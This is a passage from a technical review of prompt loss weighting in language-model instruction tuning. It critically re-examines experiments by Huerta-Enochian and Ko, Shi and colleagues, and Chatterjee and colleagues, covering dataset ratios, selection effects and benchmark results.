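In the flat region, the nominal optimum jumps between 0 and 1 from row to row, as expected when the surface has no real peak. The isolated 0.654 at a ratio of 8.0 is harder to interpret because it lies at the edge of the data, where smooth fits are least reliable, and conflicts with the flat predictions just below it. The text accompanying the table recommends up to 0.278 at a ratio of 1.5 for all tasks, but that number comes from the multiple-choice column. The figure for all benchmarks is 0.183.

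The predictions disagree with the main experiment. In that experiment, the best PLW for most multiple-choice tests was 0.01 to 0.1, but the lowest prediction for them here is 0.155. The long-answer benchmarks did best near 1, but the prediction for written answers on short-completion data is about 0.3. This second gap is partly because the written-answer column includes TruthfulQA, which did best with a low PLW. The method probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. The researchers fitted the surface on the original PLW scale, where seven of the ten tested values are bunched below 0.1, and allowed it very few bends, so it cannot easily follow a peak at 0.03.

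None of the five datasets behind the surface has a ratio between 0.082 and 1.0 or between 1.0 and 3.27, so the rows for 0.5, 1.5 and 2.0 are interpolations. Prompt inversion produced every dataset with a ratio of 1.0 or lower, and the fraction of inverted examples rises as the ratio falls. The ratio's apparent effect on the surface therefore includes the effect of inversion. Huerta-Enochian and Ko present the table as an exercise, not an authoritative guide.

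The direction of the trend may be more useful than the values. The predicted optimum for all benchmarks rises from 0.155 to 0.239 as the ratio of completion length to prompt length goes from 0.5 to 2.0, although the researchers had expected the best PLW to be higher when completions were relatively short. The trend agrees with OpenAI's old advice to lower the weight when prompts are extremely long, and with a later experiment by Chatterjee and colleagues, in which lower prompt weights were associated with better results when training prompts were longer. A simple reason is that a long prompt gets a large share of the loss even at a low weight.

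### Applying the results to very short answers

Huerta-Enochian and Ko attribute the benefit of prompt loss to regularisation, meaning that it restrains how training changes the model. They warn companies that offer fine-tuning to provide a PLW setting, because almost all datasets for language understanding have short completions. Many of those datasets have far lower generation ratios than AlpacaDataShort. One example is RACE, a collection of English exam passages with four-option questions, if the target is just the letter of the correct option. The passage, question and options might take 400 tokens, and the completion would take two, the letter and the end token, giving a generation ratio of 0.005.

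| PLW | Prompt share with 400 prompt tokens and 2 completion tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 9% |
| 0.005 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 67% |
| 0.155 | 97% |
| 1 | 99.5% |

The appendix recommends a PLW of 0.155 for any ratio up to 1. On data like these, that would leave the answer with 3% of the loss weight, and even OpenAI's default of 0.01 would put most of the weight on the passage. The experiments don't establish that such shares are harmful, and the fitted optimum on AlpacaDataShort also gave the prompt most of the weight. But the AlpacaDataShort prompts were largely model-written answers, whereas loss on a RACE prompt trains the model to write exam passages. Data like RACE are therefore a cleaner test of prompt loss than inverted examples. A developer running that test should include PLWs well below 0.01, because the prompt's share goes from small to dominant in that range.

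## Full loss on the instruction

Huerta-Enochian and Ko tried ten prompt weights, but most developers either mask the prompt or count it in full. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared these two settings on datasets with ordinary prompts. One of the datasets has completions that average only eight tokens, so it is a more natural test of very short answers than the inverted Alpaca data.

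### Instruction modelling

Shi and colleagues call their unmasked setting instruction modelling. It is full-sequence loss without the template tokens:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\;\mathbf{1}(x_t \notin T)$$

Here $T$ is the set of template tokens, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 0 for those tokens and 1 for all others. In the France example, instruction modelling drops "Answer" and the colon from the loss. The remaining six prompt targets and three completion targets have a summed loss of 11.96 nats, compared with 15.92 for full-sequence loss.

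The experiments centre on seven small datasets. LIMA has 1,030 carefully chosen examples with long answers. The three "Less" datasets contain examples from Dolly and from Flan V2, a large collection of standard language tasks. These examples were selected with LESS, the gradient-based method of Xia and colleagues. The three "Alpagasus" datasets contain Alpaca or Dolly examples that a language model selected for quality.

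Shi and colleagues mainly trained Llama-2 7B and repeated the comparison with Llama-2 13B and the older OPT-6.7B. They tested the models on 18 standard tasks in six groups: knowledge and language understanding, multilingual tasks, commonsense reasoning, mathematics and code, BBH, and safety and helpfulness. They also used MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 1.0 and 2.0. AlpacaEval 1.0 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, and 2.0 compares them with GPT-4's.

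The next table gives the Llama-2 7B results. The first number in each pair is for completion-only loss and the second for instruction modelling.

| Dataset | Examples | Generation ratio | Standard tasks, mean | AlpacaEval 1.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less MMLU Chat | 13,533 | 0.04 | 47.18 → 47.84 | 4.42 → 9.78 | 3.86 → 4.54 |
| Less Tydiqa | 13,533 | 0.17 | 48.21 → 48.70 | 5.12 → 10.10 | 4.08 → 4.36 |
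| Less BBH ICL | 13,533 | 0.31 | 48.28 → 49.15 | 36.20 → 44.15 | 4.78 → 5.03 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 3k | 2,996 | 1.55 | 46.58 → 48.95 | 13.42 → 15.11 | 4.23 → 4.06 |
| Alpagasus Alpaca 5k | 5,305 | 1.76 | 45.29 → 47.47 | 16.29 → 19.52 | 3.62 → 3.48 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 9,229 | 3.37 | 45.54 → 48.00 | 21.54 → 30.77 | 4.33 → 4.55 |
| LIMA | 1,030 | 10.61 | 48.79 → 49.60 | 33.06 → 32.94 | 4.77 → 4.83 |

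The paper's abstract reports a gain of "over 100%" on AlpacaEval 1.0. This comes from Less MMLU Chat, where the win rate rose from 4.42% to 9.78%, or about 43 more wins in 805 comparisons. Alpagasus Dolly 9k gained about 74 wins, but its relative increase was only 43% because it started higher. LIMA did not gain. For comparison, Llama-2 Chat, Meta's own tuned version of the same model, has a win rate of 79%.

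The Less MMLU Chat result also bears on the problem with prompt inversion, because the prompts in that dataset are ordinary tasks, whereas most prompts in AlpacaDataShort contain a good assistant's answer. Loss on the prompt raised the AlpacaEval score by about 5 points on Less MMLU Chat and by about 20 on AlpacaDataShort, even though completions are shorter relative to prompts in Less MMLU Chat. The two experiments used different judges and dataset sizes, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Prompt loss can probably help without answers in the prompt, but those answers probably produced much of the 20-point gain.

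### Long prompts with short completions

Shi and colleagues conclude that instruction modelling helps most when prompts are long and completions short. They compared the AlpacaEval 1.0 gains on 13 datasets, the seven above and six others. Science Literature, with a generation ratio of 0.04, gained more than Tülu V2, with a ratio of 1.74. The datasets also differ in subject, source and size, so they added three subsets of Tülu V2 with 3,000 examples each, in which prompts were about 5, 10 and 15 times as long as completions. The subsets are a fairer test because they have the same size and source, although choosing examples by length probably also changes the mix of tasks.

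Among the seven main datasets, relative prompt length has a rank correlation of 0.75 with the percentage gain on AlpacaEval, but 0.32 with the gain in points. The two datasets with the shortest completions have the largest percentage gains. The correlation is weaker for points because Alpagasus Dolly 9k has long completions and the largest point gain. Seven datasets are too few for either correlation to be strong evidence. On the standard tasks, the three Alpagasus datasets gained between 2.2 and 2.5 points and the three Less datasets gained under one point, which is the opposite of what the length rule predicts.

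The way the code averaged the loss may also have affected the comparison. The paper's formula is a plain sum, but the training code used Hugging Face's library, processed one example at a time on each GPU, and accumulated gradients to a batch of 128. With these settings, a bug in the library's gradient accumulation, which became widely known only later, would have averaged the loss within each example and then across examples.

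Suppose two examples have 217-token prompts, the average for Less MMLU Chat, and completions of 2 and 100 tokens. Under completion-only loss with this averaging, each token of the short completion has 50 times the weight of a token in the long one. If the loss also counts the prompt, the divisors become 219 and 317, and the factor falls to about 1.4. Unmasking the prompt would then also shift weight from one-word answers to more developed ones, which AlpacaEval rewards. The paper does not specify which normaliser the code used, so this possibility still needs checking.

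Shi and colleagues checked whether instruction modelling made answers longer. On Tülu V2 subsets, the two settings gave answers of similar length, and on four of the main datasets instruction modelling did not consistently lengthen them. Those four did not include Less MMLU Chat, which had the largest percentage gain.

### Few training examples

To test the effect of dataset size, Shi and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on subsets of Tülu V2 with between 1,000 and 35,000 examples, keeping prompts about ten times as long as completions in each. The advantage of instruction modelling on AlpacaEval 1.0 grew as the number of examples fell. They attribute both this trend and the effect of short completions to reduced overfitting.

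Completions are longer than prompts in Tülu V2 as a whole, but the subsets come from an unusual part of it, so the experiment tested small datasets only where completions were short. LIMA has as few examples as the smallest subset, but its completions average 443 tokens, and its AlpacaEval score did not improve, so a small dataset is evidently not enough on its own. Smaller subsets also mean less training unless the number of passes increases, since 1,000 examples in batches of 128 provide only about eight updates per pass.

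Comparing the two research groups' results gives some support for the size effect. AlpacaData and Alpagasus Dolly 9k have nearly the same generation ratio, 3.27 and 3.37. Huerta-Enochian and Ko found no significant effect of the prompt weight with AlpacaData, which has 52,000 examples. Instruction modelling gained 9 points on AlpacaEval with Alpagasus Dolly 9k, which has 9,229. Differences in data and evaluation could also explain the different results.

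### Ability kept and ability added

Llama-2 7B scored 49.32 on the standard tasks before any instruction tuning, higher than every completion-only model in the table and every instruction-modelling model except the one trained on LIMA. On Alpagasus Dolly 9k, completion-only training lowered the mean by 3.8 points and instruction modelling lowered it by 1.3. Much of instruction modelling's improvement over completion-only training on standard tasks therefore comes from losing less of the ability the model already had. With the same training data, the commonsense reasoning score fell from 75.9 to 69.7 after completion-only training and to 74.9 after instruction modelling.

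Mathematics and code are a partial exception. The untuned model scored 13.3. Tuning on Less Tydiqa raised this to 17.2 with instruction modelling but lowered it to 12.1 with completion-only loss. Tuning on LIMA raised it to 16.0 with completion-only loss, and instruction modelling added only one more point.

An untuned model is a strong baseline on these tests partly because many of them include worked examples that show the expected format (25 for ARC and 8 for the mathematics test GSM8K). But it is useless as an assistant, with an AlpacaEval win rate of 0.01%. Results for newer models are also mixed. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) found that the untuned version of Kimi-K2 scored 97.9% on GSM8K and the tuned version 95.8%. On the harder Math-500 test, tuning raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 29.0% to 67.2%.

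Instruction modelling can limit the damage that tuning does, but it also reduced some of the gains. The safety and helpfulness score fell from 55.4 to 52.6 on Less MMLU Chat, from 55.1 to 54.1 on Less Tydiqa, and from 47.7 to 44.6 on Alpagasus Alpaca 5k. The untuned model scored 42.0, so instruction modelling left the score closer to the untuned model's on all three datasets.

The mean for standard tasks weights the six groups equally, so BBH counts for a sixth although it is only one of the 18 tasks. On Alpagasus Alpaca 5k, BBH rose from 26.8 to 35.5 and accounted for two thirds of the gain in the mean. The scoring program looks for an answer after the words "the answer is", so a model that stops using this phrase can lose points for correct answers. Some of the BBH gain may come from keeping the phrase.

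The results for the completion-only model trained on Less BBH ICL look odd. It scored within 0.13 points of the untuned model in five of the six groups, closer than any other trained model, yet it won 36% of its AlpacaEval comparisons. The paper does not comment on this. The row may contain an error, so the comparison on that dataset is less reliable than the others.

During peer review, Shi and colleagues added runs on randomly chosen examples to check whether the gains depended on data selection. Instruction modelling still had the higher mean on all four random datasets. On the three that matched the Alpagasus sets in source and size, however, the gain fell to between 0.7 and 0.9 points, mainly because completion-only loss scored higher on the random data (means of 46.9 to 47.6) than on the selected data (45.3 to 46.6). Results on the selected datasets therefore overstate the gain a developer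 should expect with ordinary data. In added runs with two smaller models, Gemma-2B and Phi-1.5, instruction modelling raised the mean by 0.4 to 1.6 points.

Random noise was about as effective as prompt loss on some datasets. NEFTune, a method that adds noise to the model's input vectors during training, gave higher AlpacaEval 1.0 scores than instruction modelling on Alpagasus Alpaca 5k (21.4 against 19.5) and Dolly 9k (31.6 against 30.8). Combining the two methods raised the score further on six of the seven datasets, including from 10.1 to 23.4 on Less Tydiqa. Completion-only training on these small datasets evidently left a lot of room for improvement, and a developer could get some of that improvement without training on prompts.

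Shi and colleagues recommend instruction modelling mainly to developers with little data. They say they are not proposing it as a replacement for current fine-tuning.

### Other comparisons of masked and unmasked prompts

Masking the instruction gave better results in an earlier experiment. *QLoRA* (2023), which introduced a way to fine-tune large models with little memory, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four instruction datasets of up to 52,000 examples. Computing the loss only on the completion gave a higher MMLU score on all four, by 0.8 to 1.8 points, and raised the mean from 37.5 to 38.6. The experiment did not measure chat quality, where Shi and colleagues later found the largest gains from prompt loss.

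Support for full loss on the instruction is strongest when the prompt is a long document. *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (2023) describes versions of Llama 2 trained to read inputs of up to 32,768 tokens. The researchers added model-generated examples with long inputs and much shorter outputs to short chat data, and compared training with and without loss on the inputs.

| Training | Qasper | NarrativeQA | QuALITY | SummScreenFD | QMSum |
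|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat data only | 22.3 | 13.2 | 71.4 | 14.8 | 16.9 |
| Long examples added, inputs masked | 35.7 | 22.3 | 59.3 | 12.2 | 13.4 |
| Long examples added, loss on inputs | 38.9 | 23.3 | 77.3 | 14.5 | 18.5 |

The first three tests are question answering on long texts, and the other two are summarization. Loss on the inputs improved all five scores, most of all on QuALITY, a multiple-choice test. With the inputs masked, the long examples had lowered the QuALITY score by 12 points, so part of this gain again comes from avoiding that drop. But the score with loss on the inputs, 77.3, is also well above the score without any long examples. The developers report that loss on the inputs made learning more stable when inputs and outputs had very different lengths. The result fits the length rule better than most of the seven datasets do, and the prompts were not inverted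 answers. However, it comes from one set of training data and doesn't cover intermediate weights.

On newer models, the differences are mostly small. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30,000 synthetic examples. The average score was 39.4 with loss on the prompt and 38.7 without it. With English and French excluded, the averages were 31.8 and 29.7. One plausible reason for the wider gap is that training on the prompts gives the model extra practice in languages that were rare in its pretraining data. The researchers kept the prompt loss in their later experiments, though a difference of this size between two runs is weak evidence.

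Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* reports the opposite result for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter chat model. Masking the user's messages had little effect on most tests and improved scores by a few points. The improvement was largest on IFEval, which checks whether answers meet explicit constraints such as a word limit. The developers suspect that the model trained with masking restates the prompt less and follows the constraints more closely.

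*Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026) also considers copying, in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained to speak as film characters whose biographies appeared in the prompt. When a judge model could see everything, it picked the right biography from three in 84.0% of cases with full-sequence loss and 83.1% with masking. With masking, characters copied rare words from their own biographies in 2.7% of dialogues, against 2.9% with full-sequence loss, but from the other speaker's biography in 1.7%, against 1.3%. The mask also removed all the character's lines except the final one from the loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the prompt.

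Masking the prompt remains the usual practice, although full-sequence loss is simpler to program, as Raschka notes in *LLM Research Insights*. NVIDIA's *Stage 1*, a fine-tuning recipe for its Nemotron models, masks system and user tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* argues that loss on the prompt "wastes gradient signal" and can make the model memorise prompts. The long-document results are hard to reconcile with a general rule against loss on the prompt. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) cites Shi and colleagues where it explains that its developers masked user instructions, although Shi and colleagues introduced the opposite method.

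## Separate weights for the prompt and the completion

The experiments above kept the weight of a completion token at 1 and varied only the prompt's. Chatterjee and colleagues varied both, in a scheme they call Weighted Instruction Tuning. Each prompt token has weight $\lambda_p$ and each completion token has weight $\lambda_r$, both between 0 and 1:

$$L = \frac{\lambda_p S_P + \lambda_r S_C}{\text{number of tokens with nonzero weight}}$$

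$S_P$ and $S_C$ are again the summed token losses of the prompt and the completion. The researchers suspect that zero weight on the prompt makes a model worse at understanding new prompts, and that full weight on the completion makes it memorise common answer patterns. If full weight does cause this memorisation, lowering the completion weight $\lambda_r$ should help even when the prompt weight $\lambda_p$ is 0.

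### The grid of weights

Each weight could be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, which gives 35 pairs after excluding the pair of zeros, which would mean no training. Chatterjee and colleagues trained one model with each pair in each of 15 settings (five pretrained models times three datasets), for a total of 525 models. The datasets were LIMA, the cleaned Alpaca data and 150,000 examples drawn at random from Tülu-v2. They evaluated the models on MMLU, BBH, IFEval, AlpacaEval 1.0 and MT-Bench, and multiplied the MT-Bench grades by ten.

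None of the three datasets has short completions on average. The smallest positive prompt loss weight (PLW) in the grid is 0.2/1, so the experiment does not test OpenAI's old default of 0.01 or any positive value near it. The grid also includes PLWs above 1, up to 5, which the earlier studies did not test.

| Model | Dataset | Completion-only | Best pair | Its weights (prompt, completion) | Gain |
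|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Tülu-v2 | 28.60 | 31.61 | 0.6, 1.0 | 10.49% |
| | Alpaca | 28.29 | 32.48 | 1.0, 1.0 | 14.81% |
| | LIMA | 24.57 | 24.68 | 0, 0.4 | 0.45% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Tülu-v2 | 47.19 | 48.42 | 0.2, 0.8 | 2.61% |
| | Alpaca | 48.85 | 50.87 | 0.2, 0.4 | 4.14% |
| | LIMA | 38.15 | 38.97 | 0, 0.6 | 2.15% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Tülu-v2 | 44.68 | 44.94 | 0, 0.4 | 0.58% |
| | Alpaca | 42.08 | 42.34 | 0, 0.8 | 0.62% |
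| | LIMA | 40.44 | 41.07 | 0, 0.8 | 1.56% |
| Mistral-7B | Tülu-v2 | 63.69 | 64.69 | 0, 0.4 | 1.57% |
| | Alpaca | 53.24 | 64.02 | 0.6, 0.4 | 20.25% |
| | LIMA | 52.31 | 52.99 | 0, 0.6 | 1.30% |
| Llama-3-8B | Tülu-v2 | 54.11 | 62.70 | 0.6, 0.8 | 15.88% |
| | Alpaca | 52.54 | 59.81 | 1.0, 0.6 | 13.84% |
| | LIMA | 45.48 | 50.54 | 1.0, 0.4 | 11.13% |

The paper describes these scores as averages of the five benchmarks, but they equal the sum of the five divided by four. This makes every score 25% too high but does not affect the percentage changes between them. The table also lists a gain of 1.04% for Gemma on Alpaca, but the gain calculated from the two scores in the table is 4.14%.

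Completion-only loss is never the best of the 35 pairs of weights, and full-sequence loss is the best in only one of the 15 settings. The published average gain of the best pair is 6.55%, or 6.76% with the Gemma figure corrected. Most of that average comes from six settings with gains above 10%, while the other nine average 1.7%.

In *Taken for Granted?*, a blog post about the paper, co-author Renduchintala repeats its advice to use a prompt weight of 0 to 0.5 and a completion weight of 0.5 to 1. Only five of the 15 best pairs fall inside those ranges, and four of those five have a prompt weight of 0.

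The paper's counts of winning weights are also weaker evidence than they look. In 43 of the 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, the best prompt weight was above 0, which Chatterjee and colleagues take as strong evidence against ignoring the prompt. But 30 of the 35 pairs of weights have a positive prompt weight, so choosing winners at random would give about 64 such wins. A prompt weight of 0 won 32 times, three times as often as expected by chance. A completion weight of 1 won "only" 18 times, but chance would give 13.

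### Instruction following against conversation

The best weights differ between benchmarks. On IFEval, which checks whether responses follow explicit constraints, a completion weight of 0.4 or less was best in 9 of 15 settings. On the two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, 0.6 or more was best in 18 of 30 cases. The average best completion weight was 0.43 for IFEval, 0.55 for MT-Bench and 0.64 for AlpacaEval.

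Chatterjee and colleagues attribute this to the completion weight, but judging by the individual scores, it seems to depend on the ratio of the two weights. These are the IFEval scores of Llama-3-8B trained on Alpaca.

| Prompt weight | Completion 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 0.2 | 18.0 | 10.2 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 1.0 | 28.9 | 23.7 | 25.1 | 23.0 | 15.5 |

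The completion weight hardly affects the IFEval score when there is no loss on the prompt. When there is some, lowering the completion weight raises the score, because it raises the prompt's relative weight. Setting both weights to 0.2 gives about the same score as setting both to 1. A higher PLW therefore seems to improve the IFEval score, at least in this setting, and a developer could raise the PLW without changing the completion weight.

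### Choosing the best of 35

The headline gain compares the highest score among 35 pairs of weights with the score of one fixed pair from the same 35, on the same benchmarks. It therefore cannot be negative, and random variation alone would make it positive nearly every time. It is also unsurprising that completion-only loss never wins, because if all 35 pairs were equally good, any one of them would win in none of the 15 settings about 65% of the time.

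Repeated runs are needed to measure how much of the gain comes from selection. The researchers did not repeat runs with different random seeds, but the grid probably contains accidental repeats. Adam cancels a constant factor in the loss, so two pairs with the same ratio of weights have nearly the same objective, and the 35 pairs contain only 21 distinct ratios. For example, the five pairs with a prompt weight of 0 all use completion-only loss, and the five with equal weights all use full-sequence loss.

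This argument depends on the optimiser, which the paper does not name. It was probably one that rescales gradients, as Adam does. Under plain gradient descent, reducing the completion weight from 1 to 0.2 would have the same effect as dividing the learning rate by five, which should visibly change the result. Yet the five completion-only runs of Llama-3.2-1B on Tülu-v2 all scored between 28.60 and 28.75, compared with 22.34 for the untuned model. Runs with the same ratio differ more for the two largest models, because of noise or perhaps gradient clipping, whose effect depends on the size of the loss.

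In seven settings, the heatmaps show that the best pair of weights has a prompt weight of 0, so it has the same objective as the baseline it beat. These gains, between 0.45% and 2.15%, are therefore weak evidence about the effect of the loss function. The single win for full-sequence loss, 32.48 for Llama-3.2-1B on Alpaca, is an outlier, because the four other runs with equal weights scored between 28.49 and 29.14. Nearly all of the difference comes from IFEval, where the winning run scored 27.5 and the others 8 to 9. A fault in that run or its evaluation is more likely than a benefit that appears only when both weights are exactly 1.

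Equivalent runs can differ by as much as the reported gains. For Llama-3-8B on Alpaca, scores for the five runs with equal weights ranged from 49.99 to 57.86, a wider gap than between the baseline and the best pair of weights. Two of the five runs won about 50% of their AlpacaEval comparisons, and the other three won about 64%.

The completion-only runs also allow a rough estimate of the selection effect. In each setting, the best of the five runs beats the one with a completion weight of 1 by an average of 1.9%. The gap between the highest and lowest of the five averages 3.6%, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.6%. If no pair of weights were truly better than another and each result had normally distributed noise of that size, the best of 35 pairs would still beat a typical run by about 3.3%. Selection could therefore account for around half of the published gain.

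The same runs test whether a full completion weight causes memorisation. Averaged over the 15 settings, the completion-only scores are 43.9, 44.7, 44.5, 44.6 and 44.3 as the completion weight rises from 0.2 to 1, so lowering the weight brings no steady benefit. However, the run with weight 1 was never the best of its five, which would happen by chance only about 3.5% of the time, so a weight below 1 may still help slightly.

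### A comparison without a winner picked afterwards

Comparing the averages of groups of runs is a fairer test of the paper's advice. Six pairs of weights in the recommended ranges put some weight on the prompt, combining a prompt weight of 0.2 or 0.4 with a completion weight of 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The next table gives their mean score relative to the mean of the five completion-only runs.

| Model | Tülu-v2 | Alpaca | LIMA |
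|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +8.0% | −1.4% | −1.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.7% | +2.5% | +0.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −2.7% | −2.5% | −2.3% |
| Mistral-7B | −8.7% | +17.8% | −0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | +12.9% | +2.1% | −0.6% |

The average gain is 1.6%, with improvements in seven settings and losses in eight. Even this average is slightly biased in favour of the advice, because Chatterjee and colleagues derived the ranges from the same scores. The average gain across all 25 pairs in which both weights are positive is 0.1%.

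Despite these averages, prompt loss matters a great deal in some settings. In three of them (Llama-3.2-1B on Tülu-v2, Llama-3-8B on Tülu-v2 and Mistral-7B on Alpaca), all 25 runs with loss on both parts beat all five completion-only runs. For Mistral-7B on Tülu-v2, all 25 did worse than all five completion-only runs, by 16% on average, with large falls on MMLU and AlpacaEval. Noise would almost never separate the groups so completely. Mistral has both the largest gain and the largest loss in the table. The direction of the effect depends on the model and the data, and a developer could not have predicted it from either alone.

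### The gains on the 8-billion-parameter model

One argument for the scheme is that Llama-3-8B gained 11% to 16% on all three datasets, more than the 3.3% that selection would typically produce. The 8B model is also closer than the 1B model to what people use in practice. To show where these gains come from, the last column below excludes IFEval and gives the change in the combined score on the other four benchmarks, from completion-only loss to the best pair.

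| Setting | Total gain | IFEval, untuned | IFEval, completion-only | IFEval, best pair | Other four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Tülu-v2 | 15.9% | 21.8 | 8.2 | 35.1 | +3.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 13.8% | 21.8 | 7.8 | 25.1 | +5.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, LIMA | 11.1% | 21.8 | 38.6 | 36.3 | +15.7% |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 20.3% | 31.1 | 9.0 | 36.5 | +7.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Tülu-v2 | 10.5% | 18.7 | 4.8 | 24.3 | −6.8% |
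| Llama-3.2-1B, Alpaca | 14.8% | 18.7 | 3.2 | 27.5 | −6.8% |

The gain on LIMA depends on a poor baseline. The completion-only run with weight 1 won 26% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, and the four runs with lower completion weights won between 36% and 39%. The best pair of weights gains 3.3% over the mean of those four, which is about what we would expect just from choosing the highest-scoring pair.

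The Tülu-v2 result is much firmer. It holds for every pair of weights that puts loss on both the prompt and the completion. Most of the gain comes from IFEval, where completion-only training lowered the score to well below the untuned model's. The same drop occurred in every other case with a large gain, except LIMA. For the 1B model, IFEval accounts for the entire gain, because the best pairs did worse than completion-only loss on the other four benchmarks combined.

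Instruction tuning does not usually make a model worse at following instructions. Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that completion-only loss harms how well the model understands instructions, since it also lowers the probability the model assigns to the prompts. A fault in how the tuned models format or end their answers could produce similar IFEval scores. Mistral-7B, trained with the same loss on the same Tülu-v2 data, scored 39 and did not collapse, so completion-only loss alone is not enough to cause the problem. Reading the failed answers would help to separate these explanations, but the paper does not analyse them.

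On Alpaca, the 8B model's 25 runs with loss on both the prompt and the completion average 5.9% above the completion-only runs, a smaller gain than the headline figure. The best pair of weights puts more weight on the prompt than on the completion and falls outside the recommended ranges.

### Preference training after instruction tuning

Developers often follow instruction tuning with preference training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Chatterjee and colleagues did this for all 525 models, using about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses a frozen copy of the starting model as its reference.

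They report that, after DPO, the best pair of weights beats completion-only training by 8.01% on average. Two settings account for nearly half of this average gain. For Mistral-7B on LIMA the gain is 27%, but the winning pair has a prompt weight of 0, so its ratio of prompt weight to completion weight is the same as the baseline's. For Llama-3-8B on LIMA the gain is 29%, but DPO left all 35 models scoring below the untuned model.

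The paper also reports a more informative number, an average gain of 2.44% after DPO when the pair of weights that was best before DPO is kept. Less of this gain comes from selection because the pair was chosen before these scores were measured, although a model that started out better by chance can still keep some of its advantage. The chosen pair scored higher than the baseline in nine settings and lower in six. About a third of the total gain comes from the outlying full-sequence run of the 1B model on Alpaca.

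DPO also removed the 8B model's most consistent gain. On Tülu-v2, the best pair of weights led completion-only loss by 15.9% before DPO and trailed it by 1.2% afterwards. The 25 runs with loss on both parts had all been ahead before DPO, but afterwards they averaged 54.3, against 56.4 for the five completion-only runs. DPO evidently repaired whatever weakness completion-only loss had caused there. On Alpaca, the advantage remained, at 56.2 against 52.9. A developer who plans to run DPO should therefore compare the loss weights after that stage.

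### Sensitivity to rewording

The researchers measured robustness with the Prompt Sensitivity Index, which is how much the probability of an answer changes when the prompt is replaced with another that has the same meaning, so lower values are better. They used variants of 5,000 Alpaca prompts with spelling errors, rewordings and changes of format. Completion-only loss had the lowest value in only one setting, Mistral-7B on Tülu-v2, and it made Llama-3-8B more sensitive than the untuned model on all three datasets.

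The paper concludes that a moderate completion weight gives the best balance of robustness and performance, and that lower completion weights "consistently" reduce sensitivity, but its heatmaps are less uniform. On Tülu-v2, computing loss on both the prompt and the completion made all three Llama models less sensitive than completion-only loss did, but made Gemma and Mistral more sensitive. For Llama-3.2-3B on LIMA, with the prompt weight at 1, lowering the completion weight from 1 to 0.2 raised the sensitivity index from 1.215 to 1.367. With no loss on the prompt, the completion weight often had no visible effect. For example, all five completion-only runs of Gemma on Alpaca had an index of 0.323.

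A low index also doesn't guarantee a useful model. In 10 of the 15 settings, the least sensitive model had trained only on prompts. On Alpaca, Llama-3-8B trained this way had indices between 0.245 and 0.353, compared with 1.172 for completion-only loss, but it won fewer than 2% of its AlpacaEval comparisons.

### Training only on prompts

The prompt-only models were trained with a completion weight of 0, so the answers were never prediction targets. Chatterjee and colleagues found that prompt-only models trained on Tülu-v2 outscored the untuned models on every benchmark except AlpacaEval. For Llama-3-8B, the IFEval score rose from 21.8 to between 32.5 and 35.1, and MMLU from 51.9 to between 57.5 and 59.1. The average score was about 53, compared with about 54 for completion-only loss. On AlpacaEval, however, the prompt-only models won at most 24% of comparisons, less than half the rate of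 the completion-only models.

On Alpaca and LIMA, the improvement was mostly limited to IFEval. Prompt-only training on Alpaca lowered the 8B model's MMLU score to between 21 and 36, where random guessing would score 25. The researchers suggest that prompt-only training needs large and varied data, and that it might make use of collections of unanswered requests.

Tülu-v2 may not be a fair test of that use. It includes data from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations, and from FLAN, where some prompts contain worked examples. If the training program counted earlier replies and worked examples as part of the prompt, the models learned from answers, as they did on the inverted Alpaca data. The paper treats each example as one prompt and one response and doesn't explain how conversations were divided. Repeating the runs on single requests with no answers in them would test whether unanswered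 prompts are enough.

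## What training on the prompt changes in the model

Benchmark scores can show that training on the prompt helped, but not why. Researchers have proposed that it stabilises training, keeps the model's parameters close to their pretrained values, stops the model from memorising answers, or preserves its ability to predict prompts. They have tested each explanation by measuring properties of the training run or the finished model.

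### Fluctuations in the training loss

OpenAI used to set a small prompt loss weight (PLW) by default, explaining that it could stabilise training when completions are short. Huerta-Enochian and Ko tested this by measuring how much the training loss fluctuated. For each window of five steps, they divided the standard deviation of the loss by its mean, and they averaged the results over the run.

On all three of Huerta-Enochian and Ko's main datasets, fluctuation in the loss rose sharply as the prompt loss weight (PLW) went from 0 to a small positive value, then fell slowly to its minimum at a PLW of 1. Benchmark scores did not follow this pattern. On AlpacaDataShort, the loss fluctuated about as much at a PLW of 0.01 as at 0, but scores were much higher at 0.01. At a PLW of 1, the loss was smoothest, but scores on ARC Challenge, PIQA and WinoGrande had already fallen from their peaks. On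 the two datasets with longer completions, the loss fluctuated in a similar pattern but scores did not change significantly. Huerta-Enochian and Ko tentatively conclude that the improvement in scores is not caused by a more stable loss.

They found no obvious reason for the initial jump, but the way the loss is normalised could produce it. Suppose a model has a loss of exactly 1 nat on every token, and the program divides the total weighted loss by the number of tokens with nonzero weight. The table gives the reported loss for two batches, one with prompts 5 times as long as the completions and the other with prompts 20 times as long.

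| PLW | Prompts 5 times as long | Prompts 20 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0005 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
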